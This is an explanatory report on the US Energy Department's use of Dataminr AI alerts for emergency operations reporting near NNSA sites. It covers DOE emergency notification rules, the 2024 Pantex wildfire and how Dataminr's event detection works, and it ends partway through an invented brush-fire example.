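# The US Energy Department's use of Dataminr AI for emergency operations reporting

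## What did the Energy Department disclose?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) uses artificial intelligence from the company Dataminr to gather information about incidents near its sites. Some of those sites belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile and responds to nuclear emergencies. DOE disclosed the tool in its 2025 AI use-case inventory, a list of AI uses that most federal agencies had to publish by January 28, 2026. The department says it first deployed the tool in January 2025. It claims the tool speeds up emergency operations reporting and could save the federal government money.

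The tool is one of 340 entries on a list that DOE posted. The main public account of the entry is *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*, which FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, published the week after the list was posted. The article describes the tool as natural language processing, software that extracts information from ordinary written text. It also quotes DOE as saying that the AI stands "in place of a large team", one "that would be required for coding and development of emergency services facilitation". DOE's wording doesn't make clear whether this team would have written software, watched for emergencies, or both.

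Besides its energy programmes, DOE runs nuclear weapons sites and cleans up old ones. It also has 17 national laboratories, which employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a U.S. Senate bill. NNSA manages the programme that keeps existing warheads in working order. It also depends on outside warnings, such as the wildfire intelligence that the National Guard sends to NNSA, the Forest Service and state agencies under an arrangement called FireGuard. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes wildfires as a growing risk to nuclear sites. So a serious "incident" near a DOE site could be a brush fire a few miles away, as well as an attack or a leak.

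Dataminr's software scans publicly available information, such as social media posts, local news, official notices and public sensor data, and sends customers a short alert when something seems to be happening in a place or on a subject they care about. The US military is a large customer. *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon awarded the company a $318 million contract in August 2026, after a competition that drew eight offers, with work running to June 2031. The Air Force issued the award and expects other parts of the military to use the service too. The contract came 19 months after DOE's stated start date, and Harper's report does not connect the two, but it does show that DOE bought from an established government supplier.

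### What an AI use-case inventory is

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, first required agencies to compile these lists. Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022 through the Advancing American AI Act. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the details, and its Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 governs the current round. The Energy Department's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, the web page where anyone can download its full spreadsheet, cites that memorandum as its basis.

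Early editions of the lists were "rife with inconsistency, delays, and sometimes even errors", according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, which says the 2024 edition was a general improvement. OMB first told agencies to publish their 2025 lists by December 2, but moved the date to January 28, 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown. In April it combined the agencies' lists into one file of about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before.

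FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that DOE's list grew much faster, by 330%, which implies roughly 80 entries in the previous edition. The size of the list depends heavily on what officials think they have to report, so this growth does not show that the department's actual use of AI rose fourfold. DOE's count also jumped in 2023, when the department cited clearer rules on which research projects to include, and fell the next year.

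The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* sets out what agencies must report. An agency must list AI that it is developing, acquiring, testing or running, or has recently retired, whether its staff built the software or a company supplied it. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory. Other agencies may leave out AI that forms part of a "National Security System", along with most basic and applied research.

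We can infer a little about how DOE regards the tool from two of these rules. The first is the national security exclusion. DOE listed the tool even though it might have been expected to invoke this exclusion for a system that monitors the areas around its nuclear weapons sites. The most likely explanation is that the software handles public material and is outside the department's classified systems, though DOE has not said so.

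The second is a shortcut for common software. OMB lets agencies report twenty everyday kinds of AI use in bulk, without an entry for each product. One of these is curating news articles and updates to suit a user's preferences, which is similar to sending alerts about chosen places. DOE still gave the Dataminr tool its own entry, which suggests that officials saw it as more than a news feed. They may equally have been cautious, since OMB tells agencies to lean toward including a use when in doubt.

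### The entry, field by field

OMB's guidance gives agencies a standard form. The table below sets its main questions beside what FedScoop reported of DOE's answers.

| Question on OMB's form | DOE's answer, as FedScoop reported it |
|---|---|
| Name of the use | Not reported |
| Bureau or office | Not reported |
| Stage of development | First deployed in January 2025 |
| Problem the AI should solve | Not reported separately |
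| Expected benefits | Faster emergency operations reporting; possible savings for the government |
| Outputs | Information about incidents around NNSA sites and other DOE locations |
| Type of AI | Natural language processing |
| Vendor | Dataminr |
| Authorization to operate (formal security approval for an IT system) | Not reported |
| Personal data that the agency maintains | Not reported |
| High-impact or not | Not reported |
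| Risk management | No information in the entry |

"Not reported" means that FedScoop's article doesn't give the answer. DOE may well have answered those questions in its spreadsheet. For the last row, however, FedScoop explicitly states that the department gave no information.

FedScoop does not name the office that uses Dataminr. DOE and NNSA have an Emergency Operations Center, staffed around the clock, which monitors events and coordinates the department's response. It would be an obvious place to use a tool that speeds up "emergency operations reporting", but the user could also be a security office at headquarters, a single laboratory or several sites at once. It is only a reasonable guess that the Center's watch officers (the people on duty who read incoming information and decide whom to tell) receive the alerts.

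FedScoop also does not say which question the "large team" sentence answers. The form has separate free-text boxes for the problem, the benefits and the outputs. It also has questions about whether the agency bought or built the system and whether the project includes custom code. A phrase about "coding and development" would make most sense as a reason for buying a finished product, but its place in the form is unknown.

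### When the tool began

The January 2025 date could mark the start of regular use or of a trial that DOE later extended, because OMB's form has a single box for either date ("became operational or the pilot's start date"). FedScoop writes "first deployed", which suggests regular use.

The deployment month, January 2025, doesn't show which administration chose the tool, because President Biden left office on January 20. Federal purchases usually take months, so DOE probably made the decision in 2024. FedScoop places the tool in the context of the Trump administration's interest in speed, efficiency and AI, which fairly describes the climate when DOE published the entry a year after the deployment but does little to explain why DOE bought the software. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out that both administrations wanted agencies to adopt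 AI. The deployment came before M-25-21, the memorandum under which DOE disclosed the tool.

The consolidated inventory for 2024 was current as of December 16, 2024, a few weeks before the tool's stated start date, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a page of the federal Chief Information Officers Council. Inventories also cover software that an agency is still acquiring, so the tool could be listed there as a planned use. A listing would be good evidence that the decision predates the change of president, but the absence of one would prove little because agencies have reported unevenly. The 2025 inventory is the first to cover a period in which the tool was running.

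### The headline and the entry

"Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI" is FedScoop's wording. The DOE sentence it quotes does not use the word "offloads", and the functions FedScoop attributes to the inventory are narrower. The tool provides information about incidents, which makes reporting faster. The published wording does not assign software the other parts of emergency operations, such as judging how serious an event is, notifying other authorities, sending teams and protecting workers. DOE is partly to blame for the stronger reading, because it described its AI as standing in for a large team in an emergency function, which invites people to think the AI has replaced staff.

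The difference affects how much weight to give the outside experts in the article, who both discuss AI that takes over judgement. There is no sign that DOE's tool does this. Dia Adams, board chair of The AI Table, a Washington think tank, warned that using AI "to replace human expertise in emergency services" brings unclear decision-making, biased data and weaker oversight. Adams asked for continued human involvement, audit trails and tests under rare conditions. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, urged great care about deferring decisions to AI models, saying this gives power to the companies that shape them.

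Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University's business school, stayed closer to DOE's wording. Weymouth took it to mean that the purchase spares federal employees from "building and staffing a comparable in-house system", and thought the design was meant to support human expertise, not necessarily to replace it. Weymouth still warned against relying on an automated system before anyone has established that it works. That objection applies even if the software only supplies information, as does Adams's request for tests under rare conditions. Serious events at nuclear sites are rare, and a missed alert can delay everything the staff do afterwards.

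### What is not public

DOE did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before the article appeared, so the public account lacks several basic facts. Most of them are missing because of how the inventory is designed.

- **The product.** Dataminr sells First Alert to public bodies, and Dataminr's *AI-Powered Real-Time* also advertises separate lines for corporate security and cyber defence. First Alert is the natural candidate. The corporate product cannot be ruled out, since Dataminr markets it for securing facilities and private contractors operate most NNSA sites. The version is uncertain too. The company launched First Alert Advanced, which adds predictions of how an event may unfold over the coming hours, only in August 2026, so DOE cannot have started with it.
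- **The price.** OMB's form does not ask what a system costs. DOE's suggestion of savings thus comes without a figure for the subscription or for the team it supposedly makes unnecessary.
- **The number of users.** The form has no question on this either. DOE does publish estimated licence counts in a second spreadsheet, but these are for broad categories of AI use across the department.
- **The sites covered.** "NNSA sites and other DOE locations" could mean every facility or a handful. There may be sound security reasons for not publishing a list.
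- **Test results.** Agencies must describe any data they used to evaluate a system's performance. The form has no place for the outcome, such as how many real incidents the tool caught or how many false alarms (alerts about events that did not happen or did not matter to the site) it produced.

Secrecy does not obviously explain these gaps. OMB lets agencies remove an entry or a detail when disclosure would conflict with the law, but not to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's combined file, counts 24 entries across the government that agencies declined to detail, none of them at DOE.

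DOE may have left the risk questions blank because it was not required to answer them. The form's nine questions about testing, monitoring, training and fail-safes are compulsory only for deployed systems that an agency itself labels high-impact, OMB's term for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. DOE applied that label to 29 of its 340 entries. A companion register, *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, lists the nine of those 29 for which DOE named a vendor, and none names Dataminr. The other 20 have no vendor in that field, so the tool could still be among them. If it is not, DOE had no duty to answer the nine questions, and the blanks do not show whether anyone at the department tested the software before relying on it.

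## What must the department report in an emergency?

DOE says the Dataminr tool makes "emergency operations reporting" faster. Under the department's written procedure for this reporting, when something goes badly wrong at a laboratory, plant or site, designated people there decide whether it counts as an emergency, then notify headquarters and the local authorities.

The procedure is in DOE Order 151.1, the department's standing rules on emergency management, which bind federal staff directly and contractors through their contracts. DOE has replaced the order since it began using Dataminr. The version in force in January 2025 was Order 151.1E, *Comprehensive Emergency Management System* (2024). The current version is Order 151.1F, *Comprehensive Emergency Management System* (2026), which DOE approved on August 5, 2026. It is one of about 58 directives that DOE revised or cancelled to cut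 "duplicative, burdensome processes", according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026).

The 2026 order's main change to reporting is that it replaces the 2024 order's deadlines, which were set in minutes, with "performance-based time targets". Each site sets its own targets to suit its hazards and its means of detecting them. The old deadlines can still apply, because a contractor is bound by the version of the order in its contract until DOE amends the contract. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, has had the new order in its contract since August 18. Other sites may have moved more slowly.

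### Who keeps watch

The Emergency Operations Center belongs to NNSA's Office of Emergency Management but serves the whole department. The office also writes DOE's emergency policy and plans how the department would keep working through a disaster or a war, according to NNSA's *Emergency Management* web page.

The 2024 order made the Center, which includes a Watch Center, the point of contact for all incident and emergency notifications. From there, information goes to DOE's programme offices, the White House Situation Room, and federal, state, local and tribal agencies. The office also issues "Critical Information Requirements", a list of things DOE and NNSA leaders want to hear about immediately. Sites must report these even when they aren't emergencies. The 2026 order keeps that duty but does not reproduce the list. The list would be a sensible starting point for deciding which Dataminr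 alerts headquarters should receive, though DOE has not said that anyone used it that way.

The Center covers both NNSA sites and other DOE sites, as the inventory entry does, so it is a more likely user of the tool than any single laboratory.

DOE has another emergency office with a similar title, the Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). It deals with emergencies in the country's energy supply. After a disaster, CESER assesses the damage to regional energy infrastructure, sends responders and helps arrange the legal waivers that keep fuel and power moving. It also leads DOE's response to cyberattacks on the energy sector and manages the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

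Roughly speaking, CESER handles a storm that brings down a utility's power lines, while the plant and the Emergency Operations Center handle a loss of electricity at a weapons plant. A large storm can involve both. The tool reports incidents around DOE's own locations, so it falls within the NNSA office's area of responsibility.

### How an event becomes an emergency

The procedure starts with discovery, when workers or visitors at a site realise that something is wrong. Each site prepares for this by analysing its hazards and listing the signs that should prompt action. Some of these signs are "Emergency Action Levels", observable thresholds that the site sets in advance so that nobody has to debate them during a crisis.

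Designated decision-makers then *categorize* the event by deciding whether it is an "Operational Emergency". The order defines this as a major unplanned or abnormal incident that causes, or could cause, serious harm to health, safety or the environment. The 2026 order lists signs that typically justify the label at any site, including mass casualties, an accidental nuclear chain reaction, serious structural damage with injuries, explosives, sabotage, hostage-taking and armed attack. Staff should treat these signs as prompts for a quick judgement rather than as a rigid checklist.

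Some emergencies involving hazardous materials also get a *class*, which depends mainly on how far from the release people could receive a harmful dose. For radiation, the 2024 order sets the threshold at 1 rem (10 millisieverts), the level at which federal guidance calls for protective action. Chemicals have equivalent concentration limits.

| Class | Where the limit would be exceeded | Minimum response under the 2024 order |
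|---|---|---|
| Alert | At least 30 metres from the release, but not beyond 100 metres | Notify and assemble the site's emergency response organisation |
| Site Area Emergency | 100 metres or more from the release, but inside the site boundary | Activate the response organisation |
| General Emergency | At or beyond the site boundary | Activate the response organisation and the site's own operations centre; recommend protective actions for the public |

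Each class has a second test for nuclear weapons and their components, based on the weapon's safety or security instead of distance. Under this test, an Alert is a substantial loss of safety or security that poses no immediate threat to anyone, and a General Emergency is an actual or likely catastrophic failure that may harm workers and the public.

In the order, an "Alert" is a formal declaration by site officials, whereas a Dataminr alert is a message from a company's software and has no such standing. Most of the events that Dataminr could detect outside a site would never receive an emergency class. A brush fire or a gunman can be an Operational Emergency, but it receives a class only if hazardous material might escape.

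### Who calls whom, and how fast

The two orders treat the timing quite differently.

| Step | 2024 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the event is an Operational Emergency | Within 15 minutes of the indicators being available, and no more than 30 minutes after discovery | Promptly, against a target the site sets |
| Tell affected workers how to protect themselves | Within 10 minutes of identifying the protective actions | Promptly |
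| Notify the DOE field office, the Emergency Operations Center, and state, local and tribal organisations | Within 30 minutes of categorization | Promptly, against a target the site sets |
| Notify the same bodies of the emergency class, at sites with a hazardous materials programme | Within 15 minutes of categorization | Promptly, against a target the site sets |

Under the 2024 deadlines, a site could take up to an hour after discovering an event to notify headquarters, with 30 minutes for the decision and 30 more for the call. The maximum was 45 minutes when the site had to report a class. Good sites will be much faster. When a site discovers an event promptly and follows the rules, outside information could give headquarters a head start of at most an hour. The head start could be longer if nobody at the site has noticed the event.

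The 2024 order also required a human being to telephone the Center, with the same information going by e-mail just before or after the call. The caller had to pass on whatever was known about:

- what had happened, and when someone discovered it
- the weather at the scene
- damage, casualties and likely effects
- protective actions taken and agencies involved
- whether conditions were improving or getting worse
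- the level of public and media attention

The last item is hard for a site to report while it is fighting a fire. It is also the item that software reading social media and local news could most obviously help with. DOE's 2024 order already required sites' public information plans to identify the websites and social media that staff would monitor.

The 2026 order has no telephone rule. Sites must instead automate notifications where possible, and use commercial technology where it is cost-effective and meets cybersecurity, privacy and records requirements. The passage on commercial technology would support buying a product like Dataminr's, but it can't explain the purchase because it came 19 months after the tool's stated start date. Automated notification, which sends out what a site already knows, is also a different function from gathering what other people have made public, as Dataminr's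 software does.

### Trouble outside the fence

A site's alarms and workers are good at detecting trouble inside the site, but someone else usually notices outside events first. The order covers some of these outside events explicitly and others only by their effects.

A chemical accident that has nothing to do with DOE counts as an Operational Emergency if the chemical is likely to reach a DOE site and workers there have to take protective action. For example, a tank car derailment on a public railway upwind of a laboratory could qualify, and the railway or the local fire service would probably know about it before the laboratory did.

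Only NNSA's Office of Secure Transportation, which moves nuclear weapons and weapons material around the country, may declare and report an emergency involving one of its shipments. A site or watch officer who learned from public posts that a shipment had been in a road accident would have reason to contact the office, but could not declare the emergency.

The 2026 order's list of signs doesn't name aircraft or drones. A plane that hit a building and injured people would qualify as structural damage with casualties, but a drone flying over the fence would more likely start as a security report. An armed attack on a site is an emergency under the order. A shooting a mile away is not an emergency in itself, though it could easily lead managers to lock the site down.

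A power loss can disable the emergency response as well as the site. The 2024 order required sites with hazardous materials programmes to rehearse a severe scenario every five years, with releases at more than one facility and disruption to, for example, electricity, telecommunications, roads or help from neighbouring fire services. News of a blackout or a closed highway is therefore of some use to emergency staff even when nothing has gone wrong on site.

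### The fire near Pantex

On February 27, 2024, in high winds and dry conditions, a wildfire known as the Windy Deuce approached the Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas, from the north. The plant assembles and dismantles US nuclear weapons. *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 1, 2024* (Holloway and Stott, 2024) gives the fullest official account of the event. Holloway and Stott were resident inspectors for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at such plants.

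Pantex declared an Operational Emergency that day. The plant shift superintendent activated the response organisation, whose members reported to the on-site operations centre or an alternate one in Amarillo. Nonessential staff were to leave at 6:30 p.m., according to a plant post quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Nuclear Weapons Plant Forced To Shut Down Due To Massive Wildfires*. A small group eventually sheltered in place. The fire came within four miles of the site boundary.

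At about 10:30 p.m., officials decided that the normal day shift would go ahead on Wednesday because the threat was stable by then, according to an NNSA spokesperson quoted in the Exchange Monitor's *Pantex plant temporarily halts operations, evacuates personnel, due to nearby wildfires* (2024). The spokesperson also said that there was never an immediate fire threat on site. By early Wednesday, the plant had posted that it was open and that all employees were accounted for, Newsday (2024) reported.

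These accounts don't give the time of the declaration or of any call to headquarters, so it is unclear from them how quickly the formal report arrived. Holloway and Stott also don't mention an emergency class, which is consistent with a fire that released no hazardous material.

DOE's stated start date for Dataminr is almost a year after the fire. Even if the department had had an alerting tool during the fire, it would probably have helped little at the plant itself. Pantex has its own fire department and mutual aid agreements with four surrounding counties, and its crews went out to fight the Windy Deuce fire under those agreements, according to Pantex. So the people deciding whether to evacuate had colleagues who could tell them about the fire directly, although the plant's account doesn't say when the crews left.

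Headquarters, more than 1,000 miles away, had more to gain. But some of the most useful public information that evening came from Pantex's own posts, and the plant had to report the emergency to headquarters anyway. Press coverage was also unclear about which fire threatened the plant. The Daily Caller News Foundation described the much larger Smokehouse Creek fire moving south toward it, but the inspectors named the Windy Deuce fire. A watch officer relying on that story alone could have followed the wrong fire.

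The response itself went well. Holloway and Stott, who watched from the alternate centre in Amarillo, noted that site and local staff worked together quickly. The main improvement they recorded from the discussions afterwards was better communication between the operations centres, so that everyone had the same understanding of events.

### NNSA's separate wildfire and radiation project

NNSA is also paying for better fire information from another source. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal computer systems, has awarded the agency $28,372,000 for a project that started in December 2025. At the end of April 2026 the project was active, with no reported delay or cost overrun. The fund had transferred 37% of the money by then, and $7,788,750, a little over a quarter of the award, had been obligated.

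The Technology Modernization Fund describes three parts of the project. One improves FireGuard, the National Guard's wildfire intelligence service. Analysts currently draw fire maps by hand and have to move information between classified and unclassified systems. NNSA wants machine learning to track the edges of fires automatically, with analysts checking the maps.

Another part of the money pays for moving Turbo FRMAC, a program for assessing radiological incidents, from desktop computers to the cloud. The existing version cannot exchange data with other emergency software, so staff transfer data manually during a response. The remaining money goes to computing infrastructure for building and testing AI models related to nuclear security.

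The fund's description does not mention Dataminr. It lists the project as using an unnamed commercial product, but none of the project's three parts involves scanning public posts or news. The project also began 11 months after DOE's stated start date for the Dataminr tool. On the public evidence, the two are separate. They could complement each other in a fire like the one near Pantex. FireGuard would supply a map of the fire, and Dataminr might supply early reports of evacuations or closed roads.

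### Where outside information can enter

DOE has not published its workflow for the tool, but the order shows how a report gets from the first sign of an emergency to headquarters, and so where outside information could be useful. In the list below, the steps come from the order, and everything about Dataminr is inference.

1. Someone at the site learns of a problem from an alarm, a colleague, the fire department or a call from the county. A Dataminr alert could be that first sign, if site staff receive the alerts.
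2. The decision-maker compares the event with the site's written signs and thresholds. Public reports could support or contradict an early account of something outside the fence.
3. The site protects its workers, activates its response organisation and notifies headquarters and the local authorities. Public posts could help the caller describe media attention.
4. The Emergency Operations Center receives the report and informs senior officials and other agencies. A watch officer who had already seen a Dataminr alert could have telephoned the site first, or at least have a map open when the call came.
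5. The site sends updates until the emergency ends. Alerts could add news of road closures, power cuts or a change in the fire's direction.

The tool would most likely be used in step 4, but even there an alert would not replace the site's report. An alert can't establish whether hazardous material is at risk, and under the order, designated people at the site are responsible for categorization. The frequency of false alarms also matters, because staff at a busy site must handle a telephone call each time a watch officer passes one on.

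The Department of Energy's own reviews suggest that sites have trouble sharing information as well as obtaining it. The department's *DOE Emergency Management* (2026) summarises independent assessments of 21 emergency programmes. Assessors found that many sites lacked adequate awareness of what was happening during an incident and did not maintain an effective shared picture of it. Communication between response groups often failed in exercises. Sites have also been slow to fix such problems. They closed 19% of their corrective actions in the 2024 financial year, down from 74% the year before.

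If teams at a site do not share what they know with each other, more alerts will not fix that. The case for Dataminr is stronger at headquarters, because a watch officer with an independent source relies less on the site to call promptly and give a complete report.

DOE's standard measurements would not easily show whether the tool had this effect. Under the 2026 order, sites report quarterly on how long they take to activate their response organisation after discovering an event. Any time Dataminr saves at a site would mostly come before discovery, between the start of an event and the moment the site learns of it. None of the order's core measures covers that interval. An earlier warning could even lengthen the recorded time, since timing would start while staff still had little information to act on.

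## How does Dataminr turn public information into an alert?

Any early warning that DOE gets from Dataminr depends on how well the company's software combines scattered public messages into one alert about one place. Researchers call the core of this task event detection, which means finding the messages in a stream that describe the same new event. A brush fire might first appear as a photo of smoke, a few words on the fire service's radio and a driver's complaint about a closed road. The software has to group these messages, work out where the fire is and send an alert to the customers who asked for that kind of news.

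Nearly all public information about this process covers Dataminr's products in general, and First Alert is the best documented of them. Dataminr's *Joint Program Update*, a slide presentation for National Guard commanders in Hawaii, divides First Alert into four stages: taking in data, detecting events, setting up the customer's account, and delivering alerts.

The fullest description of the detection stage is in a much older patent application, *Methods, Apparatus and Software for Analyzing the Content of Micro-Blog Messages* (Bailey, Hendel and colleagues, 2010). Dataminr dates its first patent filing to the same year. The application describes a whole system for tracking what people on Twitter were writing about companies, intended for investors. Its inventors include Dataminr's founder, Ted Bailey. The company has changed its methods a great deal since then, but the application gives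 formulas for steps that newer company material covers in a phrase.

### Taking in the data

First Alert draws on more than a million public sources, including social media, news, sensors, the dark web, code repositories and radio transmissions. Together they produce 43 terabytes of raw data a day, according to BigDATAwire's *The AI Firm Turning 1M Real-Time Data Sources Into Actionable Intelligence* (2025).

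In the 2010 design, the software collects posts through the platforms' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. It stores each post with its time, language, author and platform, and sometimes the author's latitude and longitude. Most of these records have nothing to do with emergencies.

### Filtering and reading the text

The next step keeps only the part of that stream that might describe an event. *AI in Real-Time* (Jaimes, 2023), a talk by the company's chief scientist, lists the main questions for this step: whether a post is relevant, whether it is informative, and what its author intended. For example, someone who writes that a concert "was fire" is praising the concert, not reporting a fire. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that learns how to sort new posts by training on examples that people have labelled.

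Single posts often contain too little text to judge. In *Beyond Trending Topics*, a general study of event detection, Becker, Naaman and Gravano grouped similar tweets, then used statistics about each group to separate real events from other chatter. A system can therefore filter posts both before and after grouping them.

To compare posts, the software must turn their words into numbers. The 2010 design splits a message into words and phrases, standardises the spelling, replaces synonyms with one common word and removes word endings, so that "fires" and "fire" count as the same word. Each message then becomes a list of numbers showing which words it contains and how rare they are. By 2019 most of the company's models were neural networks, according to *AI at the Speed of Real Time* (Wilcox, 2019), a post on the company's blog. Neural networks learn from examples how words relate, so they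 can handle slang and shorthand better. One of their uses is named entity recognition, which picks out the names of places, people and organisations.

Dataminr says its software handles text in 150 languages but doesn't explain how. In general, a system can translate each post into English before analysing it, or use a model that assigns similar numbers to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. Around most DOE sites, abbreviations and local nicknames for roads are probably a bigger obstacle than foreign languages.

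### Pictures, radio and sensors

A photo can show news that its caption leaves out. *Analysis of Social Media Data using Multimodal Deep Learning for Disaster Response* (2020), a general research paper, gives the example of an earthquake tweet whose attached image clearly showed the destruction. Computer vision software labels the scene, objects and actions in a picture or video.

In 2020, Dataminr's researchers presented a method for judging a post's text and image together. Posts often pair a useful sentence with an irrelevant picture, or the reverse, and simply combining the two can make the result worse. Their model uses cross-attention, a technique that limits how much a misleading picture or caption affects the result for each post. Jaimes reports that the model beat text-only and image-only models at judging whether a post was informative, what kind of event it described and how severe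 the event was.

Audio takes more preparation. In November 2019, Dataminr co-founder Jeff Kinsey described the company's system for police and emergency dispatch radio. The software filters out noise, splits the stream into separate conversations, assigns each one a topic and estimates its intensity, reach and impact. Neural networks then pick out place names and write a headline. The recordings are often poor and full of jargon. The company also had far fewer labelled examples of radio than of text, so it retrained its existing text models on a smaller set of radio examples. Dispatch radio could be valuable for a DOE site because a county dispatcher may send a fire engine before anybody posts a picture, but the system only works where local services broadcast openly.

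Sensors produce numbers instead of words, so the software looks for readings that break a pattern. Dataminr's main published example, which Jaimes described in October 2019, uses the signals that aircraft broadcast about their position, height and speed. A model that has learned what normal flights look like flags one that drops several thousand feet, leaves its planned route and stops transmitting. This could detect a possible crash in a remote area, where there are no witnesses to post about it. It would be much less useful for detecting small drones, which generally don't carry the transponders that send these signals.

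Dataminr uses the term "multi-modal fusion" for combining all this. In an example the company gave in November 2025, one person tweets about a loud bang, another shares a video of distant smoke, and a third posts a selfie video with the fire's location in the caption. The three posts indicate a plane crash at a known place only when combined.

### Grouping messages into one event

Grouping takes in the filtered messages and produces sets, each of which should describe a single event. Bailey and colleagues start from a standard measure of how rare a word is, called inverse document frequency (IDF):

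IDF = log (number of messages ÷ number of messages containing the word)

With logarithms to base 10, a word that occurs in one in 100 messages scores 2, and a word that occurs in one in 10,000 scores 4. The software calculates this score for all the messages it has processed and again for the latest time interval. If a word that normally scores 4 scores only 2 in the last minute, people are using it 100 times as often as usual, and something may have happened.

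The software then builds the groups in four steps:

1. It picks "seed" words that are fairly rare, suddenly popular, or both, and gathers all the messages that contain each seed.
2. It keeps the densest part of each group, where the messages most resemble one another, and drops the rest.
3. If a message is in several groups, it stays only in the one it matches best.
4. Groups that are similar enough merge, and leftover messages join the nearest group.

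"Similar" here refers to cosine similarity. Each message is a list of word scores, which can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows. For these lists, it runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

The software does this every minute, then combines the results over five, ten, thirty and sixty minutes, and over longer periods. A sudden disaster can show up in the one-minute groups, while a slower story may only become visible over an hour. Twitter engineers Fedoryszak, Frederick and colleagues later built a comparable system that represented an event as a chain over time of clusters of names and terms that were trending together.

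The 2010 design then estimates the probability that a group concerns a given topic, using rules drawn from a database of related facts. In the inventors' example, the rule for the insurer AIG includes its name, stock ticker, executives and parent company. A similar rule for a DOE laboratory might include its nickname, its contractor, the nearest town and the roads to its gates.

The 2010 design could also check whether the number of posts on a topic had grown unusually fast:

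deviation = ((A2 − E2) − (A1 − E1)) ÷ t

A2 and E2 are the actual and expected number of posts in the current interval, A1 and E1 are the same figures for the previous interval, and t is the length of the interval in minutes. On the inventors' illustrative scale, a score between −10 and 10 is ordinary conversation and a score above 25 is "viral". This method suits stock markets, where the crowd's reaction is itself the news, much better than it suits a rural fire.

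### Placing the event and scoring its urgency

An emergency alert is of little use without a location, so this step turns clues in the messages, such as place names or coordinates, into a point on a map. The typical method is to look up the place names in a geographic database, using nearby names to choose between places that share a name, such as two towns called Springfield. Dataminr says it can locate events down to the individual facility.

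The location in an alert is an estimate. Esri's *Dataminr First Alert*, technical documentation from a mapping software company, shows that the coordinates arrive in fields labelled "estimatedEventLocation". Someone who posts a picture of smoke, for example, may be several kilometres from the fire. A map draws the coordinates as a dot, which can make the location look more certain than it is.

The software also gives each event an urgency label. ThreatQ's *Dataminr Pulse CDF User Guide* lists three for the company's corporate product: Flash, Urgent and Alert. The Hawaii slides show at least the first two in First Alert. When a container ship hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024, the message about closed lanes was labeled Urgent, and the message about the collapse, 11 minutes later, was labeled Flash. Alert is also the name of a DOE emergency class, so the two are easy to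 confuse, especially over the telephone.

Dataminr hasn't published a formula for these labels. Jaimes wrote in 2019 that the level depends partly on the customer, including where its buildings and travelling employees are. So the same brush fire could be urgent for a laboratory and routine for an office 50 km away.

### Writing the summary

This step takes one or more messages about an event and produces a caption of about one sentence. A Dataminr leaflet gives a typical First Alert message: "Extensive structural damage inflicted by large tornado in Little Rock, AR". The message ends with the time and a note that the information came from a local source on social media. Knowing the source matters to a watch officer, who would reasonably treat an official post differently from a stranger's.

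People wrote the first captions, and in early 2018 the company assigned the work to a round-the-clock team of "Domain Experts", such as former journalists and public officials, who took about a minute over each one. By early 2019 they had written enough captions to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The transformer produces a caption in milliseconds. Wilcox reported at the end of 2019 that a growing number of its captions went to customers without review, while the experts checked others and the company used their corrections to train the model further.

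The division of labour today is less clear. PulseAugur's *Dataminr blends generative AI with human experts for real-time intelligence*, a machine-written summary of an article in the trade publication AI Business, describes AI handling most alerts and people handling the complicated ones. If that is right, a human editor at Dataminr may have reviewed some of the alerts that reach DOE, but a watch officer shouldn't assume this of any particular alert.

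### Matching the event to a customer

In early 2025 Dataminr was producing about 400,000 alerts a day across all subjects and customers, or nearly 280 a minute, too many for any watch officer to read. The matching step compares each event's topic, place and urgency with the settings in each customer's account and produces a list of people to notify.

In a solicitation for an alerting service, which Harper quotes, the Air Force also asked for alerts "based on user-defined areas and topics of interest". The software typically matches events to a place by calculating their distance from a site and comparing it with a radius the customer has chosen, and to topics by applying a logical expression. ThreatQ's guide gives the example of a request for "hurricane" or "fire" together with "office building".

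A large radius and a long list of topics will send watch officers too many alerts about minor road accidents, while a small radius could keep them from learning of a fast-moving grass fire until it is close. Someone at DOE, or at Dataminr on its behalf, presumably had to choose these settings for every site the tool covers, but the department hasn't published them.

### Delivering it

First Alert can send alerts by e-mail, phone app, web page or API. A phone notification can reach an emergency manager who is away from a desk, while the web page suits an officer who watches a screen all shift.

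The API sends the alert into the customer's own software as structured data. Esri's version, for instance, receives each alert with an identification number, a time and estimated coordinates, and puts it on the customer's map. *The Overwatch*, a Dataminr company newsletter, said in June 2026 that more than 100 military units now use the API. It also acknowledged that staff had to pass important alerts on by hand when First Alert existed only as individual accounts. DOE staff would still have to do so if the department bought only individual accounts, but if it has connected the API to the Emergency Operations Center's displays, everyone on shift could see the same alert at once.

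### A worked example: an invented brush fire

The fire, site, messages and settings in this example are invented. The grouping follows a simplified version of the 2010 design because its arithmetic is public. A DOE site has asked for alerts about fires within 10 km, and a brush fire starts 6 km away.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:01 | A driver posts: "Brush fire by Mill Road, smoke everywhere" |
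| 14:02 | A resident posts a photo with the caption "Smoke over Mill Road" |
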